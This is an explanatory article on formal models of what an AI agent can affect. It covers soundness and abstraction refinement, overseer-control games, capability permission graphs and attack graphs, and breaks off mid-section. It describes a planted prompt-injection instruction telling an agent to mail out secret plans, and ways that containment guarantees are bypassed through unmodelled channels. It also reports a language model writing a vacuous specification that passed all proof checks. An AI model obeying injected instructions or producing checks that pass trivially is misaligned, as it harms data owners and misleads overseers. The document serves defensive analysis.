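# Choosing the level of detail in formal models of what an AI agent can affect

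## What a model of an agent's power is, and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, such as reading files, sending mail, running commands, or calling other programs. A model of the agent's power is a simplified description of the effects it can produce. It may be a graph of the agent's permissions, a set of states with the steps that connect them, or a single number, such as Alexander Turner's measure POWER. Engineers rely on such models because they cannot test everything an agent might do before releasing it. Every model leaves something out, and it cannot show dangers that depend on what its builders omitted.

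### A mail assistant at three levels of detail

Suppose a firm runs an assistant with two tools, one for reading files and one for sending mail. The assistant can read a public note and a payroll file. It can send mail to Alice, who works at the firm, and to Bob, who does not. The firm's only rule is that payroll data must not reach Bob.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a larger version of this case, in which an agent can read files at four levels of classification and send mail. An attacker has planted an instruction in one of the files for the agent to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. A correct policy blocks that message but still lets the agent send a summary of a secret quarterly report to a colleague with the right clearance.

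We can imagine two versions of the small firm. In the open firm, nothing restrains the assistant. In the guarded firm, the mail server blocks every message to Bob in any session where the assistant has opened the payroll file.

The coarsest model records only tools. It contains one path, "read something, then send something", and flags it because it might carry payroll data to Bob. The warning is correct for the open firm, though it does not identify which file or recipient is the problem. It is false for the guarded firm, and no guard the firm installs will remove it, because the model flags every assistant that has both tools.

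A finer model records which files the assistant has opened and to whom it writes. It treats any message sent after the assistant opens the payroll file as one that may contain payroll data. In the open firm, it flags only messages sent to Bob after the assistant opens that file. In the guarded firm, it flags nothing. The model can still flag harmless messages, such as when the assistant opens the payroll file for Alice and then tells Bob when a meeting starts.

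Recording the exact text of each call instead would make every possible message a separate action, and with 26 letters and a space there are about 10^143 possible messages of 100 characters. The model would also still need groups, because the rule concerns payroll data rather than particular strings. Somebody has to decide which texts reveal a salary, whether in digits, in words or in the first letters of successive lines, and that decision groups the texts again. A list of forbidden wordings would miss any paraphrase that isn't on it.

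| Model | Open firm | Guarded firm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| By tool | One correct but vague warning | One false alarm | Cannot register any guard |
| By file and recipient | Flags payroll followed by Bob | No warning | Flags harmless messages to Bob after payroll |
| By exact text | A separate warning for every harmful wording | No warning | Needs a further rule for which texts carry payroll data |

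A model can be coarse without being wrong. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a scheme with two confidentiality labels, public and secret. A firm with 10,000 files and 500 correspondents has five million pairs of file and recipient. If it labels each file public or secret and each correspondent inside or outside, it has only four kinds of pair to consider. If the labels are right, these four groups are enough to apply the firm's rule, because all the pairs in a group get the same answer. The model is too coarse when a group contains pairs with different answers. The same problem can arise within a single tool call. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that in some settings every check that gives one verdict on a whole call must either block harmless work or let an attack through.

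### Soundness, precision and refinement

The vocabulary for these trade-offs comes from program verification, much of it from abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. An abstraction is a mapping, h, from detailed states or actions to fewer, simpler ones that stand in for the full system. The model merges two states when h maps them to the same simple state. For example, "has opened the note" and "has opened the payroll file" might both become "has read something".

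The merged states still need steps between them. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, draw a step from one merged state to another whenever at least one real step leads from a member of the first to a member of the second. The result is an over-approximation, which contains all the agent's real options and possibly some that the agent does not have.

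A model is sound if everything the real agent can do appears in it. Write s → t for a real step and ⇒ for a step in the model. Then soundness requires:

- if the real system can start in s, the model can start in h(s);
- if s → t, then h(s) ⇒ h(t);
- if s is a forbidden state, the model marks h(s) as forbidden.

Under these conditions, any real sequence of steps that ends in a forbidden state has a matching sequence in the model that ends in a marked state. We can build the matching sequence step by step from the start. So if the model cannot reach a marked state, the real agent cannot reach a forbidden one.

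The last condition is easy to overlook. The tool model merges "Bob has the payroll data" and "Alice has the note" into one state. Its builder must mark that state as forbidden, even though this causes false alarms. Marking it as allowed because most mail is harmless would make the model unsound. Clarke and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that h merge only states that agree on every basic statement in the property they want to check.

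For plain sets of effects, the condition is E ⊆ Ê, meaning that the modelled set Ê contains every real effect in E. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) states this condition for "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. A skill is dangerous if it has effects it did not declare, whereas declaring effects it does not have is a nuisance that operators can spot afterwards.

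A "yes" from a sound model proves much less. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that goes from green to yellow to red and back to green. If a model merges green and yellow into one state, "go", then the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to "go", and the model allows a light that never turns red. No real light of this design does this, so the warning is a false alarm created by the merging.

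Precision is the share of a model's warnings that correspond to something the agent can really do. No automatic tool can produce, for every program, a model with no missed risks and no false alarms. Cousot (2008) explains in *Abstract Interpretation* that whether a program has a given non-trivial property is undecidable, so every automatic tool must run forever, miss errors, or raise false alarms on some programs. Cousot adds that engineers have built analysers with few or no false alarms for particular families of programs and properties. The general theory orders all possible abstractions by precision, but Cousot calls finding the useful ones "the real question".

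Refinement adds detail to a model, usually only where a warning turned out to be false. The procedure of Clarke and colleagues starts with a coarse model and searches it for a route to a failure. If there is none, the system is safe. Otherwise, the procedure tries to replay the route in the full system. If the replay succeeds, the fault is real and the procedure stops. If the replay fails, the procedure finds the merged state where it failed, splits that state just enough to remove the false route, and starts again.

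For the guarded firm, a similar loop takes two rounds. The tool model gives the warning "read, then send", but the replay fails because no real session gives Bob payroll data. If the firm splits "sent" by recipient, the warning remains, because the assistant may send Bob the note and "Bob has mail" doesn't distinguish the note from the payroll file. If the firm then also splits by file, no step leads to "Bob has the payroll data", and the warning disappears without the model having to track the exact wording of messages.

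Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest split that works is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly in every case. They instead used a fast method that finds an adequate split. On a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 memory elements, which existing tools could not handle, their program abstracted 144 variables, refined three times and found a subtle error. Needing only three rounds is encouraging, but circuit designers can supply a complete description of their circuit, and people who deploy agents seldom have such a description to work from.

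### Whose moves the model may invent

Over-approximating an agent's power is the safe way to err when checking whether it can do harm, because adding moves it doesn't have can only make it look more dangerous. But a model used to show that a human overseer can always stop the agent must under-approximate the overseer's power, including only moves that are certain to work.

Suppose the firm's security officer has a "cancel" button that works while a message waits in the firm's own queue but does nothing once Bob's provider has the message. A coarse model merges both situations into "message on its way". Under the generous rule, the model includes a step from there to "stopped", because cancelling works in at least one of the merged situations. In the model, the officer can therefore stop any message, even one that Bob's provider already has, which the real officer cannot do.

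De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan (2004), in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, deal with this by keeping two kinds of step between merged states A and B:

- a may-transition exists if some state in A has a step to some state in B;
- a must-transition exists if every state in A has a step to some state in B.

To show that the officer can force an outcome, the analyst counts only must-transitions when the officer moves and all may-transitions when the assistant moves. The cancel button has a may-transition but no must-transition, so the proof correctly fails. Splitting the merged state gives the button a must-transition from "in the queue" and no transition from "at Bob's provider".

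Suppose cancelling deletes an unsaved message and returns a saved one to the drafts folder. The officer succeeds in both cases, but no single merged state is reachable from both. De Alfaro and colleagues therefore refine the definition to let a must-transition lead to a set of states, here "deleted or in drafts", and count it as a success if every member is acceptable.

Their analysis has three possible results: the officer can definitely enforce the rule, the assistant can definitely break it, or the model is too coarse to tell. An ordinary over-approximation has no undecided result for the officer, so it reports that the officer can enforce the rule even when the model is too coarse to tell. The method assumes that the players take turns, and its inventors note that it does not carry over directly to games in which both move at once. An officer racing to cancel a message is closer to that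 kind of game.

The word "sound" can mislead here. In automated planning, an abstraction is sound if every plan that works in the simple model also has a working version in the detailed one (*Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, 2025). The officer needs that guarantee, but it doesn't show that the assistant is harmless, because the detailed system may hold options that the simple model lacks. Other fields judge abstractions by different goals. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) asks that an abstraction preserve nearly optimal behaviour, be easy to construct and make learning or planning faster. An abstraction could meet all three demands and still omit a harmful path that no good plan uses.

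### Merging cases and leaving out a channel

Critics of a model often complain that it is "too simple". The complaint can refer to two quite different errors.

The tool model merges cases that differ. With the generous rule for steps, and with every doubtful state marked as forbidden, this merging never makes the model miss a danger. The model is therefore sound, but it is close to useless because it produces so many false alarms that real dangers are hard to pick out.

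Leaving out a channel is worse. Suppose Alice's mailbox forwards a copy of everything to Bob, under a rule she set up years ago and forgot. The assistant opens the payroll file and writes to Alice, and Bob receives the data. The guarded firm's mail server does not block the message, because the assistant never wrote to Bob. The file-and-recipient model wrongly gives a "no" here, and so does the more detailed exact-text model. Security researchers would say that the assistant lacks permission to write to Bob but has the authority to reach him. Refinement does not help, because it splits states already in the description and cannot add a forwarding rule that is missing from it. Cousot makes the general point that a check may be sound on the model and unsound on the system.

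Both errors appear in a recent proof about agent software. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) starts from the coarsest possible model of an AI, in which the AI may choose any action at any moment. This model covers honest, confused and hostile systems, so the proof needs no assumption about the AI's aims. The software around the AI then has to reject every forbidden action. Moon and Varshney verified this for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, using Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. Their version lets the agent read files only inside one folder, call only listed tools, and take only a limited number of steps.

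The guarantee holds only if every outside effect passes through the interface that the model describes. A direct call from Python code, open network access or a fault in the operating system would bypass it. Moon and Varshney list this as one of three ways in which a verified system can still fail. The others are a failed proof, which Dafny detects, and a policy that does not express what its writers meant. An example of the last occurred in their own trial runs, in which a language model wrote formal specifications. One of the test programs had sensitive effects for which the template provided no field. When the language model could see the program's code, it left the corresponding field empty. The safety condition then applied to nothing, so it was trivially true, and the specification passed all three quality checks and the final proof.

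Moon and Varshney also describe the opposite case. If the interface offers a general command line, every effect may well pass through it, so no channel is missing. But the model then has a single action, "run a command", which covers both listing a folder and erasing it. The guarantee is only as strong as the controls on the command line.

Omissions are hard to find because nothing in the model shows that something is missing. One remedy is to build the model from a tool's code rather than its documentation. *ACaM* (2026) does this for the tools that agents use. Conventional program analysis settles everything it can, and a language model makes only the remaining judgments and may not weaken an established fact. This covers effects written in the tool's code, but it would not find Alice's forwarding rule, which is in a mailbox setting.

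A model can also omit whole types of harm. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) surveys programs that check agents for faulty workflows, excessive privileges and exposed data, and reports that none specifically checks whether an agent can repeat a costly action without limit. The mail assistant could send Alice the public note a million times without breaking the payroll rule.

### The arithmetic of alarms

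A sound model can still fail the people who use it by producing too many false warnings. In a system with 1,000 possible paths, of which 5 are dangerous, a sound model flags all 5. If it also flags 20% of the 995 harmless paths, or 199, the staff receive 204 warnings, of which about 2.5% are real.

In general, if N is the number of paths, d the number of dangerous ones and f the share of harmless paths that a sound model flags, then

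precision = d / (d + f × (N − d)).

When danger is rare, precision depends mainly on f, the share of harmless paths that the model flags. Halving f from 20% to 10% raises precision only to about 4.8%. For half the warnings to be real, the model can flag no more than one harmless path in 200.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same calculation for programs that watch computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the detector catches both and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in a thousand, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real. Reducing false alarms raises that share far more than improving detection does here. With a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are real, and the share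 is still 58% if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions.

Real tools for finding software bugs start with a higher share of true warnings than the example above. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) collects 200 warnings about Android device drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms, a precision of 20%. Its system, Evident, has a language model reconstruct the code around each warning and leaves the verdict to sound program analysis. In the best run, it removed 102 false alarms and lost no confirmed bugs, so 40 of the remaining 98 warnings were real. Every language model that gave the verdict itself discarded some confirmed bugs. Evident is an example of refinement because it adds detail only around a suspect warning. The base rate still limits the precision that such a filter can reach. If it removed the same proportion of the 199 false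 alarms above, 72 would remain, and only 6.5% of the remaining warnings would be real.

The 204 warnings are still useful because the model is sound, so the 796 paths it did not flag need no further attention. An unsound model might flag 1% of the harmless paths and find 4 of the 5 dangerous ones. It would give about 14 warnings, 4 of them real, with no indication that it had missed a dangerous path. A team that investigates every warning should prefer the sound model. A team with time for only 50 warnings would find 1.2 dangerous paths on average by picking at random from the sound model's 204, but would find 4 by checking all of the unsound model's warnings. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly treats the burden of interrupting people as a basic measure of an access system, and prompt fatigue as a security weakness.

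Precision also depends on the unit counted. In the open firm, the tool model gives one warning, which is correct, so its precision is 100%. If we instead count pairs of file and recipient, the same warning covers four pairs, of which one is dangerous, and precision falls to 25%. Two models with different levels of detail can be compared only if both are scored in the same unit. A supplier who reports few warnings and a high hit rate may simply have chosen large units.

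## Revocable access and permission graphs

Programmers often need to give one program access to another and revoke it later. In 1974 Redell described the Caretaker, a proxy program for this purpose. It is a good test for permission graphs because its code is only a few lines long, but some influential analyses imply that it cannot work.

Security researchers give programs human names, so in this section Alice, Bob, Carol and Dennis are all programs. Suppose Carol is a calendar service, and Alice must give Bob, a scheduling assistant, access to Carol for a week. They run on a capability system, in which a program can call another only if it holds a reference to that program. Programs cannot forge references, and references never expire. If Alice simply gives Bob a reference to Carol, Bob can still call Carol after the week ends.

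Alice therefore creates a Caretaker, a pair of objects that share one variable, the target. One object, the proxy, forwards every message it receives to the current target. The other, the revoker, sets the target to nothing. Alice gives Bob the proxy and keeps the revoker. After Alice uses the revoker, Bob can still send messages to the proxy, but it has no target to forward them to.

Spiessens and Van Roy, in *A Practical Formal Model for Safety Analysis in Capability-Based Systems* (2005), use the Caretaker as a touchstone for formal models. They add Dennis, a program that Carol is willing to share, which here could be a room-booking service. The graph has these edges, each of them a reference:

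- Alice → Bob, Alice → Carol and Alice → proxy;
- Bob → proxy;
- proxy → Carol;
- Carol → Dennis.

Alice's revoker works only if an edge Bob → Carol can never appear, because Bob could use that edge to bypass the proxy. An edge Bob → Dennis is acceptable, since Carol may answer a request with a reference to Dennis. Bob keeps that reference even after Alice revokes his access to Carol, because the proxy can block only the messages that pass through it.

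The proxy's code never gives out its own reference to Carol. The edge Bob → Carol therefore cannot appear unless Alice gives Bob the reference or Carol includes one in a reply. A useful model should let us conclude this without reading Bob's code.

### The access matrix and the safety question

In the mid-1970s, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's *On Protection in Operating Systems* gave questions of this kind their standard form. Their model is a matrix with a row for each subject (an active program) and a column for each object (anything a subject can act on, including other subjects). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the matrix. If certain rights are present, a command performs a fixed sequence of operations, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects or objects. In their example, the process Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and gives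 the process Joe the right to execute Code and read Data.

The safety question asks whether some sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not hold it before. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system. Their proof makes the matrix imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell.
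2. The symbol in a tape cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another right, which sits with the subject at the machine's reading position.
4. Each move of the machine becomes a command that tests for the state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones. When the machine runs past the end of the tape, the command creates a new subject.

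The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine this for every Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide safety for every matrix and set of commands.

The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems. Harrison and colleagues compare it with a result about grammars. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet language designers routinely prove that the grammar of a given programming language is not. They also found an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation, but saw little use in it, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

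Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* (2005), call it a myth that the theorem makes safety undecidable wherever owners choose who may use their files, though many later researchers had read it that way. They studied the scheme of Graham and Denning, to their knowledge the first of this type, and gave a safety-checking algorithm whose running time grows no faster than the cube of the input size. Apart from a few simple cases, an outsider can gain a right to a file in this scheme only if somebody holds the right in a form that allows copying, or owns the file directly or through a chain of owners. Indirect ownership matters because an owner who destroys a subject inherits whatever that subject owned. The algorithm looks for an untrusted subject in either position, and it needs only the current matrix, even though the system may go on creating files indefinitely.

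Those chains also reveal a flaw in some earlier advice. Wherever owners can grant rights, the answer to the safety question is trivially "unsafe", since an owner can always leak them. Harrison and colleagues therefore proposed deleting the owner and any other "reliable" subjects from the matrix before the test. But suppose a reliable subject owns the payroll file, and an untrusted subject owns the reliable one. The untrusted subject can destroy the reliable one and inherit the file. If the reliable subject is deleted from the matrix, the model misses this route and is no longer sound. Li and Tripunitara keep trusted subjects in the matrix and assume only that they don't initiate changes.

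The answer to the safety question can also depend on what "before" means. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected two errors in the 1976 journal version of the work and questioned its definition of safety. Taking a right away from Joe and giving it back counts as a leak if "before" means immediately before the operation, but not if it means in the starting matrix. Safety is undecidable on either reading, but only the second matches what the owner of a file would want to know.

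### Take and grant

The take-grant model came out of the search for a set of rules with a decidable safety question. It replaces arbitrary commands with four fixed rules. The model is a graph with two kinds of node, subjects that can act and objects that cannot, and each edge carries the rights that one node has over another. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, states the rules, in which x is always a subject:

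- **take:** if x has the take right over y, x may copy for itself any right that y holds;
- **grant:** if x has the grant right over y, x may copy to y any right that x holds;
- **create:** x may create a new node and have any rights over it;
- **remove:** x may give up any of its own rights.

Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, works through an example that happens to have the shape of the Caretaker. With the names changed, Bob has the grant right over the proxy, and the proxy has a right over Carol. Bob cannot take anything from the proxy, but can still obtain the right over Carol:

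1. Bob creates an object, D, with take and grant rights over it.
2. Bob grants the proxy the grant right over D.
3. The proxy grants D its right over Carol.
4. Bob takes the right over Carol from D.

The right has travelled against the direction of the edge from Bob to the proxy. A similar method works for take edges. So if two connected subjects both cooperate, rights can pass either way between them, regardless of which way the edge points or whether it carries take or grant. Bishop calls a group of subjects connected by such edges an "island". Every member of an island can obtain any right that another member holds.

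Objects cannot cooperate, so the direction of edges matters again when a route between two islands runs through objects. A right can cross only along certain patterns of edges, called "bridges", such as an unbroken chain of take edges from one subject to another. Under the full theorem, a subject can obtain a right if some node holds it and a chain of islands and bridges connects that node to the subject. The conditions change slightly when the node at either end is an object.

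This theorem makes safety decidable in time linear in the number of nodes and edges, because a search of the starting graph can find all the islands and bridges. Newly created nodes such as D help rights to move, but only along routes that the theorem already covers. In the Turing-machine proof, by contrast, each new subject gave the machine more tape and let the computation continue.

### Why take-grant condemns the Caretaker

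For Bob and Carol, the linear-time test wrongly indicates that Bob can obtain the reference. The route to the reference depends on step 3, in which the proxy gives away its right over Carol, but the real proxy has no code for doing that.

Spiessens and Van Roy tried other ways of drawing the same program. Giving Bob the take right over the proxy is worse, because he can then take the reference to Carol in one step. If the proxy is a passive object, it cannot use its reference to Carol, so it forwards nothing. Giving Bob only read and write rights over the proxy blocks the route, but then he can exchange only data with Carol and can never receive a reference to Dennis. An analyst could also build the proxy out of several nodes, some of them passive, but the drawing would no longer resemble the program.

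Take-grant offers only two kinds of behaviour: a subject may do everything its rights allow, and an object does nothing. The Caretaker's proxy fits neither, because it forwards requests but never hands over its own reference.

Snyder's work on conspiracy makes such warnings easier to judge by giving a method for finding the smallest number of subjects that must act before a right can move. Here the number is two, Bob and the proxy. Because the warning depends on the proxy's cooperation, an analyst at least knows to read the proxy's code.

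### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* (2003) that thirty years of formal work had analyzed permission when it should have analyzed authority. A program's permissions are the operations it may perform directly, while its authority is every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs. Bob has permission to call the proxy but not Carol, yet he has authority to change the calendar until Alice uses the revoker.

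The security researcher Alan Karp gives a more everyday example in a mailing-list discussion that began with Nicol (2026), in *Permity*. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page, but the server shows its contents to anybody who requests the page. Someone who looked only at the permissions would wrongly conclude that the file was a safe place for secrets.

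The gap between the two notions can be very large, as two Unix commands for copying a file illustrate:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

The first command passes two file names to cp, which must open the files itself. The user might name any file, so cp needs permission to open every file the user can. In the second command, the shell (the program that interprets what the user types) opens both files and passes cat two file descriptors, which are references to those files alone. Today's systems still run cat with all of the user's permissions, but it doesn't need them here.

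If a system withheld those permissions from cat, a graph of what cat may touch would contain only two files, and it would be correct even if an attacker had written cat. The graph for cp contains every file, and only someone who reads the code can establish that cp touches just two. Engineers can sometimes gain precision by restructuring the system, without adding detail to the model.

Nobody can predict in general what authority a program will end up with, so analysts compute bounds, of which Miller and Shapiro distinguish two kinds. An arrangement-only bound uses only the permissions and how they can spread, so in effect it treats every program as hostile. This bound is sound, and they describe its two possible results as a reliable "no" and a "maybe". A partially behavioural bound also uses what the analyst knows about some of the programs.

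### Mistaken impossibility results

Miller and Shapiro's main criticism is that researchers who relied on permission graphs declared several things impossible that working capability systems already did. For example, Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that revocation was infeasible where references are unforgeable, although Redell had shown how to do it in 1974 and nobody had found a fault in his reasoning. An analysis that counts only permissions does seem to support their claim. Bob never had permission to call Carol, so Alice had none to revoke, and Bob keeps his permission to call the proxy that forwarded his calls to Carol.

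Military rules require information to flow one way, so a program with "secret" clearance may write to one with "top secret" clearance but not the reverse. Boebert argued in 1984 that a capability system could not enforce this, because the secret program could send a reference through the channel instead of a message, and the top-secret program could use it to write back. Miller and Shapiro answer with a channel that accepts only integers. The arrangement of references alone suggests that the channel might pass on anything it receives, but its code shows that it cannot pass on a reference. Later authors cited Boebert's argument as settled for almost two decades. In 2003 Boebert called the paper "no more than an offhand remark".

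The third was confinement, which means running an untrusted program so that it cannot leak its input. Suppose Max sells a calculator program and Cassie wants to use it on private figures. Max delivers the code inside a "factory", a small program that Cassie trusts. The factory stores only text, so every calculator it makes starts with only the references that Cassie supplies. Miller and Shapiro compare this with buying a pocket calculator and seeing that no wires come out of it. The argument relies only on the factory's behaviour, so it holds even if Max's code is arbitrarily complex and hostile.

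These answers are convincing for the channels they cover, but Miller and Shapiro exclude covert channels, such as signals that one program sends by varying its timing. Spiessens and Van Roy show how easily a related leak can return. If the secret program can detect when its top-secret partner reads from the one-way channel, the partner can send a message backwards by choosing when to read.

Permission graphs can also understate access. In 1984, Karger and Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of all the subjects with permission to access a compromised object. If an attacker compromises Carol, Bob will not be on that list, even if he has been using Carol through the proxy for a week. A forecast of future permissions, by contrast, exaggerates Bob's access to Carol.

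Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, put both notions on a formal footing, using a small object-oriented language, and distinguish four bounds: current, eventual, behavioural and topological. If the topological bound is the one that uses the arrangement alone, the Caretaker comes out like this, as long as Alice and Carol keep their side of the bargain:

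| Bound | What it takes into account | Can Bob call Carol directly? | Can Bob affect Carol? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | The situation now | No | Yes, until Alice revokes |
| Eventual | What all the programs will in fact do | No | Yes, if Bob calls in time |
| Behavioural | Known behaviour of some programs | No | Yes, but only through the proxy |
| Topological | The arrangement of references | Maybe | Maybe |

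An analyst would ideally use the eventual bound but usually cannot compute it, and so uses the behavioural and topological bounds instead. Analysing the Caretaker requires the behavioural bound.

### From two kinds of behaviour to 256, and then to rules

A behavioural bound needs a way to describe behaviour, and Spiessens and Van Roy's first attempt shows that more detail does not always help. They classify a program's actions by whether it starts an exchange or answers one, whether it gives or receives, and whether references or data are passed. This makes eight kinds of action, such as giving out references in answer to a call. The model records which of the eight a program might perform, so it has 2^8 = 256 types of behaviour, where take-grant had two. An exchange can happen only if the types of both programs allow it.

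The 256 types are enough to describe the integer-only channel and verify that it defeats Boebert's attack. They cannot verify that the Caretaker is safe, because they distinguish programs by how they act, and the Caretaker's safety depends on which reference the proxy acts on. The proxy must be able to give out references so that Bob can receive Dennis, but no type can limit it to giving out Dennis. Under these types, the proxy might therefore also give out Carol.

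Four extra behaviours solved the immediate problem by describing a relay, a program that passes on what it receives but never what it held at the start. As a relay, the proxy may pass on Dennis, received from Carol, but not Carol, held from the start. With suitable limits on Alice and Carol as well, the model now shows that Bob can obtain Dennis but not Carol. However, the new behaviours overlapped with the old ones and complicated the modelling.

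In their last version, Spiessens and Van Roy describe a program's behaviour by rules that mention other programs. The proxy's rules amount to this:

- it calls only Carol;
- it accepts any reference that a caller gives it, and passes it to Carol;
- it gives callers only those references that Carol has given it in reply.

Only what a rule permits can happen in the model. Alice's rule permits it only to give Bob the proxy. Nobody has examined the code of Bob or Dennis, so their rules permit everything.

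This lets the analyst choose the level of detail for each program. The proxy gets precise rules because the false alarm arose there, while unknown programs are modeled as coarsely as in take-grant. The process closely resembles the refinement loop of Clarke and colleagues, except that a person does the refining instead of an algorithm. The false route fails at step 3, so the analyst adds detail to the model of the program that was supposed to perform that step.

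To keep the calculation finite, the method lets programs in the model gain references and knowledge but never lose them, an assumption also used in models of network attacks. The model therefore cannot directly represent the moment when Alice switches the proxy off. Spiessens and Van Roy suggest using two proxies, one for the time before and one for the time after, and requiring that everything between Bob and Carol go through the first. The model can then show that Bob cannot bypass the proxy, but someone has to read the proxy's code to check that it stops forwarding when Alice uses the revoker.

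### When a program does not behave as expected

The obvious objection to relying on behaviour is that it can change. An attacker may take over a program, or its owner may update it. A language model may refuse a request and later grant it when it is worded differently. Karp makes a related point in the exchange with Nicol, that if a program changes its behaviour, the authority of everyone who can call it also changes, even though their permissions stay the same. A behavioural bound can therefore go out of date without any change in the permission graph.

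Miller and Shapiro accept much of this. They recommend arrangement-only analysis for potential adversaries, and reserve behavioural analysis for programs the analyst has good reason to think they understand. Such programs can be small. The proxy, the factory and the integer-only channel each take a few lines, and each restricts programs of any size. The approach does not require the analyst to have confidence in Bob, which would be reckless.

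Computing both bounds also shows which access depends on how the trusted programs behave. For example, the edge Bob → Carol appears in the arrangement-only bound but not in the behavioural one. If an attacker takes over the proxy, Bob may gain permanent access to Carol. An engineer can use the difference between the two bounds to list what could go wrong if trust in these programs is misplaced, and to find the few lines of code that most need careful review.

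For a language model, the answer depends on its place in the graph. If Bob is a language model, nothing changes, because the analysis already assumes Bob could do anything. If a language model replaces the proxy and decides what to forward, the analyst has no dependable rules for its behavior and must assume it could do anything too. In that case, the analyst should act on take-grant's warning.

A designer might overlook Carol's behavior. The Caretaker works only if Carol never sends out a reference to itself, and a language model in Carol's position might do so if Bob asked in the right way. Alice can guard against this with a stricter proxy that passes data but blocks all references, though Bob then loses access to Dennis. The model with 256 types is enough to show that, with this proxy, Bob cannot obtain a reference to Carol, whatever Carol does, as long as Alice does not introduce them.

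This remedy assumes that references are distinct from data, as they are in a capability system. Miller and Shapiro note that data is not protected the way references are, because a program can have any number it can work out, "whether 3 or your private key". Many services that AI agents use identify their callers by a password or an access token, which is text. If Carol put its own token into an ordinary reply, a proxy that passes only data would deliver it to Bob.

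## Attack graphs of company networks

The Caretaker involves so few programs that an analyst can read all the code that matters. A large company has hundreds of thousands of computers and accounts, and its security staff want to know how far an intruder could get from any one of them. They use attack graphs, which show how control of one machine or account leads to control of others. Suppose an intruder takes over a receptionist's computer while a technician is logged in to it. The intruder could use the technician's account to get into a file server that the technician administers, and find the payroll system's password in a file there. A tool that checks machines one at a time would miss this route, because each machine may look acceptable on its own.

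### Graphs of whole network states

In 2002, Sheyner and colleagues built attack graphs with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. Longstaff and Wing reprinted the work in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). Each node describes the whole network at one moment: which services run where, which machines can connect to or trust each other, how much control the intruder has over each machine, and whether an alarm has sounded. Each edge is one attack step.

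Their example network has two computers behind a firewall, one of which runs a database. An intruder on the internet knows four kinds of attack and wants full control of the database machine without setting off the alarm. One route in the graph is:

1. exploit a flaw in the first machine's remote-login service to gain full control of it;
2. from there, write a file on the database machine that makes it trust the first machine;
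3. log in to the database machine without a password;
4. exploit a flaw in a local program to gain full control.

The alarm system monitors only traffic between the internet and the two machines, so it cannot detect steps 2 to 4.

Sheyner and colleagues proved that, within the description they gave the model checker, the graph shows as attacks all the sequences of steps that break the security rule, and no others.

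This accuracy requires a lot of computation. The description of the small network takes 91 bits, which allows 2^91 states, or about 2.5 × 10^27. The intruder can reach only 101 of them, and the program finished in about five seconds. The researchers then added two machines, four attacks, several flaws and a more flexible firewall. The intruder could now reach 6,190 states, and the attack graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. The graph took two hours to build, although the model checking took only five minutes. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) tried the tool on ten machines with five flaws each, and the graph had ten million edges.

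The growth comes from combinations. If an intruder can take over ten machines independently, there are 2^10 = 1,024 sets of machines the intruder might hold at some moment, and 3,628,800 orders in which to take all ten. Each further machine doubles the number of sets. Most of these distinctions are unnecessary for someone who only wants to know whether the database is exposed.

On a small network, the detail can still be useful. Because each state records whether the alarm has sounded, Sheyner and colleagues could compare places for a second sensor. With detection rates they chose arbitrarily, the intruder had a 20% chance of succeeding unnoticed. Putting the second sensor between the two machines cut this to 2.5%, while putting it on the database machine cut it only to 16%.

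### Graphs of single facts

Ammann and colleagues proposed a coarser model, also in 2002. Its nodes are single facts, such as "the attacker runs code on the file server", and it assumes that an attacker never loses a privilege. Lippmann and Ingols (2005), in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, called the method the best research algorithm to date. However, the method's computing time could grow as the sixth power of the number of machines, which limited it to networks of a few hundred machines.

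Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, expressed the same idea as logical rules. Scanners report the facts about each machine, and a short list of rules derives what an attacker could do with them. Two of the rules amount to this:

- if the attacker runs code on one machine, and the network lets that machine connect to a service on another, the attacker can send messages to that service;
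- if the attacker can send messages to a service, and the service has a flaw that lets outsiders run code, the attacker runs code on its machine.

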